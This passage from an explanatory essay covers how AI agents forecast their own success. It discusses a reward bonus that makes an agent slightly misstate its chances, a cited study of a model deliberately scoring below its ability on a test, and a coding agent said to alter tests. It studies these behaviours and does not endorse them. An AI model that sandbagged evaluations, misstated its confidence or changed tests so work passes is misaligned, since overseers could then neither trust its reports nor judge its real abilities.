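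The agent's forecasts became much more accurate. The average gap between its stated confidence and how often it succeeded, measured over bands of similar forecasts, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. The agent also got better at telling from its first step which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. One version of the reward added a small bonus for forecasts near 0.5, to keep the agent from always answering 0 or 1. This bonus encourages the agent to misstate its chances slightly, since an agent with a true chance of 0.2 gets the highest expected reward by saying about 0.29.

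An agent's forecast can also affect its actions when the agent uses it to plan. Barkan and colleagues consider a model that deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose its target is 40 per cent and it estimates that it can answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly. It answers half the questions as well as it can and deliberately gets the rest wrong. If it can answer only 50 per cent correctly, it scores about 25 per cent. Its overconfidence makes it miss its target, which could help an examiner notice the deliberate underperformance.

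Training an agent on its own record can also change its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models in this way. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the record, but their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. Suppose the coding agent checks its work less when it is confident, so that its chance of passing is 0.9 minus half its credence. At a credence of 0.8, it passes half the time. If a developer trains it to lower its credence to 0.5, it checks more and passes 65 per cent of the time. Only a credence of 0.6 matches the agent's pass rate once the agent holds it, and the developer can find that figure only by measuring again after each round of training.

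Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues for this reason that training should always use the model's current state. He trained models to report checkable facts about their own processing, such as which of several hundred internal components had been most active on a given word, and they learned to do so without losing other abilities. These reports describe something present in the model when it is asked. The coding agent's tendency to alter tests may not be present then, in which case the agent has to learn about it from the log, as its user does.
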